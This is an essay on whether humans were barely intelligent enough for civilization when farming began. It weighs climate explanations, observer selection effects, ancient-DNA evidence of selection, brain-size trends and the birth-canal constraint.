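The Conversation argues that our ancestors must have reached today's level of intelligence before human populations separated, around 300,000 years ago, because all living populations have similar levels of intelligence. But that similarity also fits a capacity that arose later and spread. Populations that have separated can still interbreed, which carries useful genetic variants from one to another, and selection can push several populations in the same direction.

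One commenter on Reay's essay argued that the first civilization we know of was probably not the first, because conquerors usually destroy their rivals' records and take credit for their inventions. Reay replied that it is much harder to erase the remains of a major city that people lived in for a thousand years. Jericho, for example, is older than the Sumerian city of Ur, but archaeologists see no sign that it became a major city until much later. In any case, a lost city would have to be tens of thousands of years old to change the model's answer much.

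### Climate, population and crops

If people were able to farm long before they did, something else must have held them back, and the best-supported candidate is climate. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that farming was impossible during the last glacial period. They argue that once the Holocene, the present warm period, began about 11,600 years ago, almost everybody was bound to develop farming eventually.

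Their main evidence is ice from Greenland, which records temperature changes over periods as short as a decade or so. During the last glacial period the climate swung sharply over centuries, and sometimes within a decade or two. Off California, sea temperature varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. The air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million against 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow more slowly when carbon dioxide is scarce.

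Farmers cope badly with conditions like these. Even now, bad weather may destroy about 10% of a country's crops, and Richerson and colleagues suggest that the floods and droughts we now see once a century might then have come once a decade. Stored grain can get people through a winter but is little help against several bad harvests in a row. Hunter-gatherers could eat whatever was doing well that year, but people who kept switching foods would never have stayed with one plant long enough to turn it into a crop and learn to live on it.

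The Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean come close to a natural experiment. During a warm spell from about 14,500 to 12,900 years ago, they settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. Then the climate turned cold and erratic for more than a thousand years, a period called the Younger Dryas, and the Natufians went back to moving from place to place. When the climate steadied, people in the region began to domesticate the same plants.

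The climate explanation predicts that order of events, although some archaeologists think hardship during the Younger Dryas drove the Natufians to plant their first crops. Richerson and colleagues answer that about 15 similar swings earlier in the glacial period produced no farmers anywhere. Their word "impossible" may still be too strong. According to The Conversation, the climate probably left farming possible in some places, and a single sheltered valley might have been enough to get it started.

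Another explanation is that people took up farming when the world filled up and wild food ran short. Richerson and colleagues show that populations grow much too fast for this to account for a wait of tens of thousands of years. They use the logistic model, in which growth slows as a population approaches the largest number that the land can feed. If *g* is the growth rate when food is plentiful and *z* is the population as a fraction of that largest number, the time it takes to grow from *z*₀ to *z* is

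time = (1/*g*) × [ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) − ln(*z*₀/(1 − *z*₀))]

At 1% a year, a population grows from 1% of the number its land can feed to 99% of it in about 920 years. If the Old World could feed 100 million people, 10,000 people could fill it at that rate in only about 1,400 years.

Population could still matter in another way, because more people have more ideas and groups in contact can copy each other's. A thin and scattered population may therefore take a very long time to build up the knowledge that farming needs. Richerson and colleagues allow for this possibility. Dry air and low carbon dioxide reduced the area where farming could have worked and left the suitable places farther apart, which would have slowed the spread of inventions. Low population density may thus be one way the climate delayed farming.

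Crops and animals explain where farming began better than they explain when. Reay, following Jared Diamond, notes that farmers in the Middle East's Fertile Crescent had access to plants from three continents, and that the long dry season there suits grains, which keep for years. Stored grain can feed a city through bad years. By 6000 BC, people had improved on the crude stone pits of about 9500 BC with raised-floor buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. But the wild grasses grew there long before anyone farmed them, so they can't explain why farming began when it did.

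An article in The Conversation suggests that people had no reason to farm while there was big game to hunt. Farming is harder work than foraging and gives a worse diet, so hunters may have taken it up only after they had wiped out the mammoths and giant sloths. This explanation is plausible for some places but fits others badly. Australia lost its giant kangaroos and wombats about 46,000 years ago, yet Richerson and colleagues list it among the regions where nobody farmed until Europeans arrived. Africans domesticated crops even though Africa kept most of its large animals.

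All of these explanations imply a longer delay, which weakens the claim that humans are barely above the threshold. A species that was clever enough to farm but was prevented by the climate for 50,000 years could have become cleverer in that time. At 0.01 SD per thousand years it would have gained 0.5 SD, which is probably small enough to fit Bostrom's argument, but at ten times that rate it would have gained 5 SD.

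### The previous warm period

Reay dates the previous warm period, or interglacial, to 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, which makes it longer than the present one has been so far. *Homo sapiens* already existed. If people were clever enough by then and needed only a warm climate, they should have started farming 100,000 years earlier than they did.

Early humans may not have been clever enough yet to start a civilization. Reay agrees that 100,000 years is long enough for the mind to change, perhaps in attention span or in the ability to live under written laws. But he sees no evidence that it did, and offers another explanation. A growing brain needs a fatty acid called DHA. In Reay's account, early humans got it from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa until about 80,000 years ago, when a new gene let them make it from other foods. Before that, they could not cross the dry country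 to the north and reach the Fertile Crescent.

Fossils are evidence against this. Archaeologists have found *Homo sapiens* skeletons roughly 90,000 to 120,000 years old in the Skhul and Qafzeh caves, in what is now Israel, so some people had reached the region before the gene's supposed date. The gene also does not explain central Africa. A lake full of fish is a good place to settle, and Africans later domesticated crops independently of the Fertile Crescent.

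Reay also suggests that a population's average IQ can shift within a few generations when calories become easier to get. One reader took Reay's main point to be that a better food supply raised IQ, which made civilization possible. Another replied that Reay was also saying that good conditions had to last while people slowly worked out technologies such as grain storage. The slow build-up of technology is the more convincing explanation. By Reay's own account, hunter-gatherers seem to have eaten better than the first farmers, so it is hard to see how farming could have raised IQ through diet, at least at first.

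Richerson and colleagues, the main advocates of the climate explanation, concede more to the timing argument than Reay does. They think it very likely that people in the previous interglacial were "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing agriculture. Those people may have had modern skeletons, but their behaviour was still archaic, and archaeologists have found none of the tools associated with heavy use of plants.

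Climate could still partly explain why civilization did not begin earlier. Antarctic ice shows each earlier interglacial as a short, sharp peak of warmth, without the long steady stretch of the Holocene. But other evidence from the last interglacial counts against this explanation. Carbon dioxide was higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years, and some records suggest that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago.

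Ten thousand stable years should have been enough for somebody to start farming. Richerson and colleagues say that people around Jarmo, an early farming village in the Near East, went from ordinary hunting and gathering to settled agriculture in about 4,000 years. So if the stable period was real, the people of that time lacked something that later people had. They might have had brains as good as ours but not yet the grinding stones, the knowledge of plants or the customs that farming builds on.

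### Separate beginnings

Farming began about ten times, in places that had no contact with one another at the time. Richerson and colleagues list seven well-understood centres: the Near East, northern China, southern China, sub-Saharan Africa, the Andes, central Mexico and the eastern United States. New Guinea and Amazonia are possible additions. Each centre started with its own plants. People in eastern North America, for instance, were growing sunflowers and marsh elder about 4,000 years before maize reached them from Mexico.

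An online debate in 2025 was about whether the timing of the first farming is better explained by climate or by a threshold of intelligence. One side pointed out that people had lived in the Fertile Crescent and much of the rest of the world for at least 40,000 years without farming, and then isolated groups on several continents took it up within a few thousand years. These groups could hardly all have evolved past the same threshold at the same time, but the end of the glacial period affected all of them at once.

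The threshold explanation would require a big coincidence. Suppose the groups separated 60,000 years ago at the same level of intelligence, their intelligence kept rising, and each began farming when it reached the threshold, the earliest 12,000 years ago and the latest 6,000 years ago. The first group would have taken 48,000 years to reach it and the last 54,000, so their average rates of rise could have differed by only about an eighth. That is very little for populations living in deserts, forests and mountains thousands of miles apart.

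The other side of the debate agreed that the changing climate set off farming but thought the timing argument survived. The last glacial period lasted about 100,000 years, whereas humans took millions of years to evolve from apes, so the climate delayed civilization for only the last part of that evolution. And if human intelligence had levelled off long before, it is hard to explain why civilization didn't begin in the previous interglacial. The first side saw two possible answers. People might have been close to farming by then and needed another 100,000 years of gradual evolution to start. Or selection might have been unusually strong for part of the glacial period, perhaps when the population was very small. The change that mattered might also have been something other than a bigger brain.

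I̶f̶ both sides are right about their strongest point, we can put rough limits on when people crossed the threshold.

Groups that separated about 60,000 years ago all turned out to be able to farm, so their common ancestors probably were too. Nobody farmed in the previous interglacial, so people about 120,000 years ago probably could not. Farming would then have begun between 50,000 and 110,000 years after people became able to do it. Over that time, intelligence would have risen above the level farming required by 0.5 to 1.1 SD at the slower hypothetical rate, 5 to 11 SD at the faster one, and 0.2 to 0.4 SD at the rate seen in fossil brains.

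Neither limit on the delay is firm. The delay could be shorter if interbreeding spread a later improvement among the groups. It could be nearly 300,000 years if the people of the previous interglacial lacked only knowledge or steady weather. But the rate is the bigger uncertainty, and archaeology provides little evidence about it. Ancient DNA provides more direct evidence, though mostly for the last 10,000 years or so.

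### Why every civilization finds itself above the threshold

We need the dates, and not just the fact that we are here, to judge how humans compare with the threshold, because anyone who asks belongs to a species that has already crossed it. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions an observer needs to exist limit what any observer could find.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the effect in a related question, how hard it was for evolution to produce human-level intelligence. They compare a case in which such intelligence appears on most planets with life and a case in which it appears on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilization would find that evolution had produced its ancestors. We therefore can't tell which case is ours just from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth.

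We have a civilization, so we must be at least clever enough to start one, but we can't tell from that fact alone how far above the threshold we are. Civilizations might usually begin as soon as a species is clever enough, or species might usually wait 200,000 years for a stable climate. In either case, every species that asks how far past the threshold it is will already have reached it.

The fact that humans were the first species on Earth to build a civilization is also weak evidence that we had only just become clever enough to do it. Shulman and Bostrom note that a species with human-level intelligence may prevent others from evolving, by taking over the role of dominant tool-user and driving its rivals extinct. Most civilizations would then find no equals on their own planet, whether their intelligence was barely enough for civilization or far more than enough.

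Details beyond our existence can still be informative, as Shulman and Bostrom show with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. In the timing argument, our existence is like waking up in a room, and the dates of farming and the ice ages are like the room number.

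A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. It would make easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution before any fossil evidence was considered, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such strong conclusions from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Applied to the excess, the rule would favour whichever mix of rate, delay and threshold produces the most observers like us, but that mix is no easier to estimate than the excess itself.

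The dates of evolutionary steps are also evidence about whether intelligence rose smoothly or in jumps. Shulman and Bostrom define a "hard step" as one so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. In an example they borrow from the economist Robin Hanson, people have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. Those who succeed seem to have spent about the same time on each hard lock, even if one would normally take a million years. The hard steps in our history should likewise be spread fairly evenly over billions of years.

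Two hard steps, meaning highly improbable evolutionary changes, are very unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps over 4.5 billion years, and the last was just completed, the chance is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one occurred since the split. Most of the climb from an apelike ancestor was therefore probably ordinary evolution. This fits the premise of a slow rise, although a single lucky step could still have carried humans well past the intelligence needed for civilization.

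## Whether natural selection on intelligence had stopped

If civilization interrupted a rise in intelligence, more intelligent people were still having more children when farming began. If the disadvantages of greater intelligence already balanced its advantages, selection for it had levelled off by then, perhaps long before. The period is recent enough that thousands of skulls and a good deal of DNA survive. Neither answer would show that intelligence has a natural ceiling, but either would help explain why human intelligence stopped where it did.

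### Brains before farming

Neanderthals had bigger brains than people today, but not clearly bigger than those of *Homo sapiens* living at about the same time. The comparison depends on which skulls are included. Tattersall gives an average of 1,567 ml for ten "classic" and late eastern Neanderthals, compared with an overall Neanderthal average of 1,415 ml. The 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls in the same paper, from the Upper Palaeolithic (the last part of the Old Stone Age), fall in between at 1,499 ml. In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues found averages of 1,459 ml for 14 Neanderthals from the past 115,000 years and 1,458 ml for 136 *Homo sapiens* from before the end of the last ice age.

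DeSilva's team also found no trend in the brain volume of *Homo sapiens* between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago. If that is right, the last burst of growth in Gingerich's series, which began 700,000 years ago, happened mostly before our species appeared. *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes another study in which growth slowed about 300,000 years ago, under pressure from energy costs and climate. Brain volume had therefore probably been level for nearly 290,000 years when farming began, so civilization did not interrupt its growth, though it may have interrupted a rise in intelligence.

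Even the earlier growth in brain size may owe far less to directed natural selection than biologists had thought, according to *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), a University of Tübingen press release about a study in Nature Communications.

Besides the Neanderthals, Yudkowsky cites people with unusually large heads as evidence that recent selection for larger brains was weak. Their mothers survived the birth, so human heads do not seem to be at a hard limit on size. Selection could therefore have enlarged brains somewhat if bigger ones had brought many more offspring, but apparently it did not.

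This conclusion is only about size, because a smaller brain isn't necessarily less able. Yudkowsky compares the brain to lighting. If your rooms are already as bright as you like and you buy more efficient bulbs, you keep the same brightness and spend less. A brain with better wiring could likewise shrink and do the same work, or even shrink a little and do more. A shrinking brain would imply that one of the two returns had fallen since earlier times. Either extra ability led to fewer additional offspring than before, or a larger brain added less ability.

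### The dispute over shrinking brains

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, argued that brains have shrunk, and very recently. They gathered 985 measurements of skull capacity from the past 10 million years, fitted a series of straight lines to them, and estimated the dates at which the slope changed. Growth sped up 2.1 million years ago, slowed 1.5 million years ago, and turned into a decline about 3,000 years ago, though that last date could be anywhere from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago. The decline was about 50 times as fast as the earlier growth, and their slope implies a loss of about 11% over 3,000 years.

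Body weight also fell, by about 5 kg, but that would account for only about 22 ml of the lost brain volume, less than a fifth of the total. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people had begun to store knowledge outside their heads and to make decisions in groups, so each person could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy. They compare humans with ants, which also live in large societies with a division of labour. But ant brains have both grown and shrunk as societies became more complex, so the comparison is consistent with human brains growing or shrinking.

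Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, replied that the skulls could not support the claim. Only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the change was supposed to have happened, and those came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Another 578, more than half the sample, came from the last 100 years. Complex societies also arose at different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date makes little sense as a test of their effect. When Villmoare and Grabowski kept only *Homo sapiens* and averaged the skulls within each century, they found no change in trend over the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000.

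DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that averaging by century gives one odd skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. The team removed a collection of doubtful origin, added 13 skulls from the disputed period and a few other samples, and compared the ice-age average of 1,458 ml with a modern average of 1,304 ml. With other modern samples, including one of 5,288 skulls, the loss was still 100 to 150 ml, or about one standard deviation of brain size.

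Comparing ice-age fossils with modern collections could mislead if the two came from different parts of the world. The reply avoids this problem by citing several declines within single regions. In China, 718 male skulls show a 7.2% decline between the Bronze Age and the present. The shrinkage is therefore probably real. Its date is much less certain, and finding no change among 23 skulls doesn't show that brains stayed the same size.

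In Advanced Science News' *No, the human brain did not shrink*, Villmoare sees no reason for selection to shrink the brain, since human survival depends so much on solving complex problems. But if DeSilva and colleagues are right, selection began to favor smaller brains once people could rely on each other's knowledge.

In any case, a loss of one standard deviation in brain volume would imply little about ability. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3. Even if size caused all of that correlation, the loss would predict a fall of only 0.3 SD, or 4.5 IQ points, and Yudkowsky lists childhood nutrition and parasites among the other possible causes. Albert Einstein's brain, at about 1,291 ml, was slightly smaller than DeSilva's modern average. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* adds that culture and technology advanced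 while brains became about 10% smaller. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because knowledge can accumulate over generations even if people are no abler than their ancestors.

### What ancient DNA adds

Ancient DNA preserves variants that affect how a brain works, while skulls record only its size. The largest study so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, Nature, April 2026), compared DNA from 15,836 ancient people with DNA from 6,438 living people. The ancient remains come from Europe and the neighbouring Near East and span 18,000 years. The data for 10,016 of the ancient people were new.

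A genetic variant can become more common without being useful. Migrants may bring it with them, or it may spread by luck in a small population, which geneticists call drift. For each of 9.7 million variants, Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted an equation of this form:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *s* × *t* + *g*

Here *p* is the variant's frequency in the population where a person lived, *α* is a constant, *t* is the date and *s* is the strength of selection. The term *g* stands for ancestry. Its values are correlated among people with similar genomes, so it accounts for differences in frequency that relatedness can explain. Suppose farmers from the Near East carried a variant more often than the hunters they replaced. Its frequency would jump when they arrived, but so would the share of farmer ancestry, so the jump would be attributed to *g*. Only a trend that continues among people of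 similar ancestry contributes to the estimate of *s*.

The team found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted. Excluding a cluster of immune genes, the median strength of selection was 0.86%, enough to take a variant from 10% of the population's gene copies to about 33% in 10,000 years. Yet this steady selection explained only about 2% of all the changes in frequency, so migration and drift could easily have outweighed it.

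Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of variants, most with effects too small to detect one at a time. The team therefore used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants and weight each by its measured association with a trait in living people. They then tested whether the average score changed over time by more than ancestry would predict. The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 SD per 10,000 years (standard error 0.12), the score for years of schooling by 0.63 SD, and the score for household income by 1.12 SD. Most of the selection happened before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend fell towards zero.

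Earlier claims about selection on height had been discredited because researchers had not fully corrected for ancestry, so the team tested its method on height. The height score changed enormously over time, but the change disappeared once the team corrected for ancestry. For schooling, the team repeated the analysis with genetic associations measured in East Asians, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to migrations into Europe, and still found the rise. Associations measured within families, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the home their parents provide, also indicated a rise, but the evidence was much weaker.

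The score rose by 0.74 of its standard deviation among living people, but it captures only some of what makes people differ, so the rise it predicts in intelligence is smaller. If the score explained 5% of the variance in test results, a figure used only for illustration, its correlation with them would be √0.05, or about 0.22. The predicted rise would then be 0.74 × √0.05 ≈ 0.17 SD, or about 2.5 IQ points in 10,000 years. That is close to the slower of the two hypothetical rates in the timing argument, whereas taking the score at face value would give a rate close to the faster one. Variants missing from the score may also have shifted intelligence in either direction.

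It is also unclear what selection was favouring. Researchers measured these associations in industrialized societies, using measures such as household income and intelligence test scores that did not exist in the Bronze Age. Akbari and colleagues point out that the variants behind higher scores overlap heavily with those behind a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Selection might have acted on how bodies store fat and raised the intelligence score as a side effect. The team also tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest, such as persistence, but could not tell which part selection had favoured.

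The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, raises another difficulty. A score usually relies on marker variants that tend to be inherited along with the ones that affect the trait. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations and changes over time, so the same score can mean different things in a Bronze Age village and a modern city. Partly for this reason, the study by Akbari and colleagues gives no basis for ranking living populations by intelligence. It also followed only one region through time and did not compare it with others. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier". Similar selection may have happened elsewhere. The same team has studied 1,800 ancient genomes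 from eastern Eurasia and found 40 variants under selection there, but much less ancient DNA survives in Africa's heat.

The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection. If skulls really shrank by a standard deviation, this result is slight evidence that the cause was something like diet rather than selection, unless the score is too weak to reflect the change.

### A climb or a moving balance

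If the intelligence score tracks ability even loosely, selection for intelligence continued for thousands of years after farming began, through the first cities and the invention of writing. This fits the idea that the rise of intelligence was interrupted, provided that "interrupted" means technology began to change far faster than genes could, not that selection stopped.

A shift in the balance would produce much the same pattern. Farming changed what people ate, how they lived and what they had to plan for, and it could have raised the level of ability that brought the most offspring. The population would then have risen towards the new level and stopped, much as the score rose and flattened out. Akbari and colleagues note that such an adjustment takes about 100 generations, or 2,900 years at their figure of 29 years per generation. A longer rise would need conditions that kept changing,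 which is plausible for the period between the first villages and the Roman Empire.

The score would already have been rising before farming if it was part of a long climb, but flat if farming upset a balance. Akbari and colleagues say that more genomes from over 8,000 years ago would add the most statistical power, so the evidence is thinnest for the period that would settle the question. Either way, people were probably not at a limit of ability when civilization began, and selection still had plenty of genetic variation to act on.

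### Miles's argument that culture ends selection

*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a Philosophy Now essay by James Miles, argues that selection on intelligence must stop at the human level in any species anywhere. Miles reasons that cleverer animals are better at cheating each other, and that cheating is easier to control in small groups, so chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. This keeps animal intelligence low. Our ancestors escaped this limit when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which could hold thousands of strangers together. Once culture bound the group, natural selection had nothing left to act on, and intelligence stayed where it was. By his argument, aliens would have stopped at the same point, with an average IQ of around 100.

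The ancient DNA contradicts the claim that culture ended selection. Selection needs only inherited differences that affect how many children people leave, and culture creates such differences as well as removing them. Hawks gives the example of gene variants that let adults digest milk. They spread only among people who kept dairy animals, so a cultural invention started the selection. According to the Broad Institute's summary, selection sped up after farming began, when people were already living in the large groups that Miles thinks ended it. Hawks adds that a population a hundred times larger produces a hundred times as many useful mutations. The contradiction holds even if the intelligence score was really tracking body fat, because Miles's premise is that selection had nothing left to act on at all.

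The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that civilization may eventually end selection for intelligence or even reverse it. The trend in the score faded about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland selection has lowered the score for years of schooling over the past century. But this evidence comes from one part of one planet. A species whose most intelligent members had the largest families could keep getting more intelligent for as long as its civilization lasted.

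Test makers set the human average at 100 by definition, so the figure adds nothing to Miles's argument. The argument requires every species to develop culture at the same level of ability, but Miles gives no reason why species with different brains and ways of living should do so.

Miles and Bostrom share the premise that culture takes over soon after a species becomes clever enough for it. Bostrom infers that our intelligence is near the lowest possible for a technological species, while Miles infers that it is the highest evolution can produce. Even if Miles's argument were sound, it would apply only to minds produced by natural selection, not to machines. A civilization that learned to alter its own genes could also raise its children's intelligence past the level where selection had left it.

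## Whether the birth canal limited brain size

The volume of human brains seems to have levelled off long before farming, so civilization can't have stopped its growth. Writers on AI often point to childbirth instead. *Human-level is not the limit*, on AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, argues that human heads have to fit through the birth canal, but an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The claim about AI is plainly true, but childbirth explains the size of our brains only if the mother's pelvis limits the newborn's head and the newborn's head limits the adult brain.

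### The obstetrical dilemma

Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but giving birth to a large-brained baby calls for a wide one. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named this problem the "obstetrical dilemma" in 1960. Hominins were walking upright at least 4 million years ago, but their brains did not begin to grow much until about 2 million years ago, so large-headed babies had to pass through a pelvis that selection had already reshaped for walking. Washburn thought the evolutionary compromise was for babies to be born at an earlier stage of development, with more of the brain's growth happening after birth.

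Babies fit tightly through the birth canal. Most have to turn on the way down, because the canal is widest from side to side at the top and from front to back at the bottom. *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) reports that labour is obstructed in 3–6% of births worldwide, mostly because the baby's head or shoulders are too large for the mother's pelvis. Without medical care, obstructed labour often kills the mother or the child. In Ethiopia, it accounts for about one in seven maternal deaths, according to *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm*. Deaths on that scale should favour women with wider canals, so it is puzzling that the canal is still so narrow.

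### The cliff-edge model

Mitteroecker and colleagues explain the puzzle with a quantity *D*, the size of the newborn minus the size of the mother's birth canal. The baby fits if *D* is below zero. Up to that point a higher *D* is better, because larger newborns are more likely to survive and a narrower canal seems to have advantages for the mother. Above zero the baby gets stuck, and before safe surgery fitness fell to nothing. If we measure *D* in standard deviations and set fitness at the edge to 1, the model is

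fitness = 1 + *b* × *D* if *D* ≤ 0, and 0 if *D* > 0

where *b* is the fitness gained per standard deviation. The best place for any single birth is right at the edge, but selection cannot put every birth there. Heads and pelves both vary, and half of the genes that affect the baby's size come from the father, whose genes have no connection with the mother's pelvis. The values of *D* therefore form a bell curve, and selection mostly just shifts the whole curve towards the edge or away from it. With *b* = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

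| Average value of *D* | Obstructed births per 1,000 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the edge) | 500 | 0.46 |
| 1 SD below the edge | 159 | 0.73 |
| 1.7 SD below the edge | 45 | 0.78 |
| 3 SD below the edge | 1 | 0.70 |

Average fitness is highest when the average birth is 1.7 SD below the edge, which leaves 4.5% of births obstructed. At 3 SD below the edge, almost every baby fits, but the population loses more fitness from smaller babies or wider canals than it gains from safer births.

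We can also see why the curve stops where it does. A small shift towards the edge adds a little fitness to every birth that still fits, but pushes the births already at the edge over it, and they lose everything. The gain and loss are equal when

*b* × (share of births that fit) = height of the bell curve at the edge

With *b* = 0.1, both sides are about 0.095. The share of obstructed births rises to 11.1% if men share the genes for a narrow pelvis and benefit from having one, since men don't face the risks of childbirth.

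The model restricts only *D*, the difference in size between the head and the canal. If both grew by the same amount, *D* and the share of obstructed births would stay the same. Obstructed births can therefore persist indefinitely even if heads have not reached a maximum size.

The share of obstructed births also indicates how strongly selection favours a tighter fit. According to Mitteroecker and colleagues, a rate of 2–6% implies that relative fitness rises by 0.06 to 0.16 per standard deviation of *D*, which is moderate compared with the median of 0.15 for traits measured in animals. If selection were three times as strong (*b* = 0.3), the formula would give about 17% obstructed births. Strong selection for bigger newborn heads, with a pelvis that could not widen, should therefore have made childbirth even more dangerous than it is.

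Caesarean sections provide a possible test because they let mothers and babies survive when the baby is too large for the pelvis. If 3% of babies are too large at the start, the model predicts a rise to about 3.6% after two generations. In *Over the edge* (2026), Watson and colleagues compared Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013 and found that the share at risk of a mismatch had risen from 0.05% to 14.6%. In *New Publication* (2026), the KLI, a research institute whose president is Mitteroecker, describes this as strong support for the model.

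The nearly 300-fold rise is weaker support for the model than that, because the model predicts a rise of only a fifth over two generations. Something other than relaxed selection must explain most of it. The births come from two countries, and better food enlarges babies a generation before it enlarges mothers' pelvises. The Swiss rate of one in 2,000 also fits the model poorly, since Mitteroecker and colleagues built it to explain a mismatch in several births per hundred.

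### What a wider canal would cost

If heads and birth canals can grow together, the limit on head size depends on how much a wider canal would disadvantage the mother. Washburn argued that it would make walking harder. Warrener and colleagues tested this in *A wider pelvis does not increase locomotor cost in humans* (2015). They compared hip width with the energy that male and female American college students used to walk and run, and found no correlation.

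Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reply that the sample was small and consisted of recreational runners. Someone whose hips made running difficult would probably not have been in it. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found that energy use rose weakly with hip width among the women. Grunstra and colleagues also reanalysed a study that used a computer model of the muscles to estimate the effort of 23 women over 348 trials. Wider hips went with more effort, although the effect fell to about a third after they accounted for weight, height and speed. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since a weak effect is easy to miss in a small sample. Neither has found that slightly wider hips would severely impair movement.

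A much larger study, *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (Xu, Kun and colleagues, Science, April 2025), analysed X-ray scans of 31,115 volunteers aged 40 to 80 from the UK Biobank, a health database. The team marked 17 points on 293 scans by hand, trained a neural network to find the same points on the rest, and used them to calculate seven measurements of each pelvis, including three of the birth canal. They found 180 places in the genome where variants were associated with pelvic shape, and estimated that common variants explain 32–48% of the differences between people.

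People with wider canals reported walking slightly more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip, but less back pain. The results for childbirth were clearer. Women with genes for a narrower canal had more emergency Caesareans. Those genes overlapped with genes for labour obstructed by the shape of the mother's pelvis, but not by the position of the baby, which makes it more likely that the width of the canal was the cause.

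The best evidence that wide birth canals do harm came from studies of the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle and tissue that holds up the abdominal organs. These organs hang from the spine in four-legged animals, but in upright ones they press down on the opening of the pelvis. Women with a wider entrance to the canal had 21% higher odds of prolapse, in which organs sag out of place, after the team accounted for how many children they had borne. In about 200,000 other women, each step up in a genetic score for a wider entrance was associated with only about 4% higher odds of prolapse. The KLI reports that Fischer and Stansfield (2026) reached a similar conclusion from clinical data, modelling and comparisons between species.

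All of these disadvantages increase gradually with the width of the canal. But they could increase steeply beyond the range that Xu and colleagues measured, because women with extremely wide pelves may have left few descendants.

Xu and colleagues also found that heads and canals tend to vary together. The genetic correlation between the width of an adult's head and the width of the canal's entrance was 0.22, so selection for larger heads would widen the canal slightly as a side effect. A match between mother and baby also makes birth safer by reducing the spread of *D*:

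variance of *D* = variance of newborn size + variance of canal size − 2 × covariance

Suppose newborn size and canal size each have a variance of 1. The standard deviation of their difference, *D*, is √2, or 1.41, if they are unrelated, and √1.6, or 1.26, if the correlation between them is 0.2. With this correlation, fewer newborns are too large for the canal at the same average fit.

The canal has also responded to selection in the past. Women have larger canals than men in every population that researchers have studied, despite having smaller bodies on average, and Neanderthals had the same difference, according to *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*. In Xu and colleagues' data, the genes that affect the angle at the front of the pelvis partly differed between the sexes. Evolution can therefore widen women's canals without widening men's to the same extent.

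### What sets the time of birth

Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) challenged the other half of Washburn's account. In *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, they argued that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than the mother can supply. On this hypothesis, a woman can sustain only about 2.1 times her resting energy use, and a much longer pregnancy would push her past that limit. If energy alone determined the timing of birth, a wider pelvis would not lead to later births.

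Human pregnancy is about as long as expected for a primate of our size, and newborns have brains and bodies at least as large as expected. Xu and colleagues found no association between the shape of the pelvis and the length of pregnancy. Grunstra and colleagues, who defend the dilemma, accept that evolution did not shorten human pregnancy. Washburn's compromise is therefore wrong if it means that babies are born early, though it could still be right in the sense that more of the brain's growth happens after birth.

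Even if the energy hypothesis is correct, the pelvis still limits a baby's size, because a baby that is too large gets stuck whatever triggers labour. Grunstra and colleagues think that the size of the fetus, the mother's energy supply and the canal evolved together, since a baby has to suit both the mother's pelvis and her metabolism. There would have been little selection for a canal much wider than the largest baby a mother could feed, so we cannot tell from the tight fit which limit came first. This matters little for the comparison with machines, because computers are not limited by a mother's pelvis or metabolism.

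### Births in other primates

Webb, Haeusler and colleagues (2024) simulated births in chimpanzees and humans and measured the average gap between the baby's head and the pelvic bones. *Birth*, a University of Zurich press release about their work, reports that the gap was as small in chimpanzees as in humans. If other primates have the same tight fit, large human brains cannot be the whole explanation for it. The team argues that the tight fit developed gradually as apes evolved, and that human births are harder mainly because upright walking twisted the birth canal.

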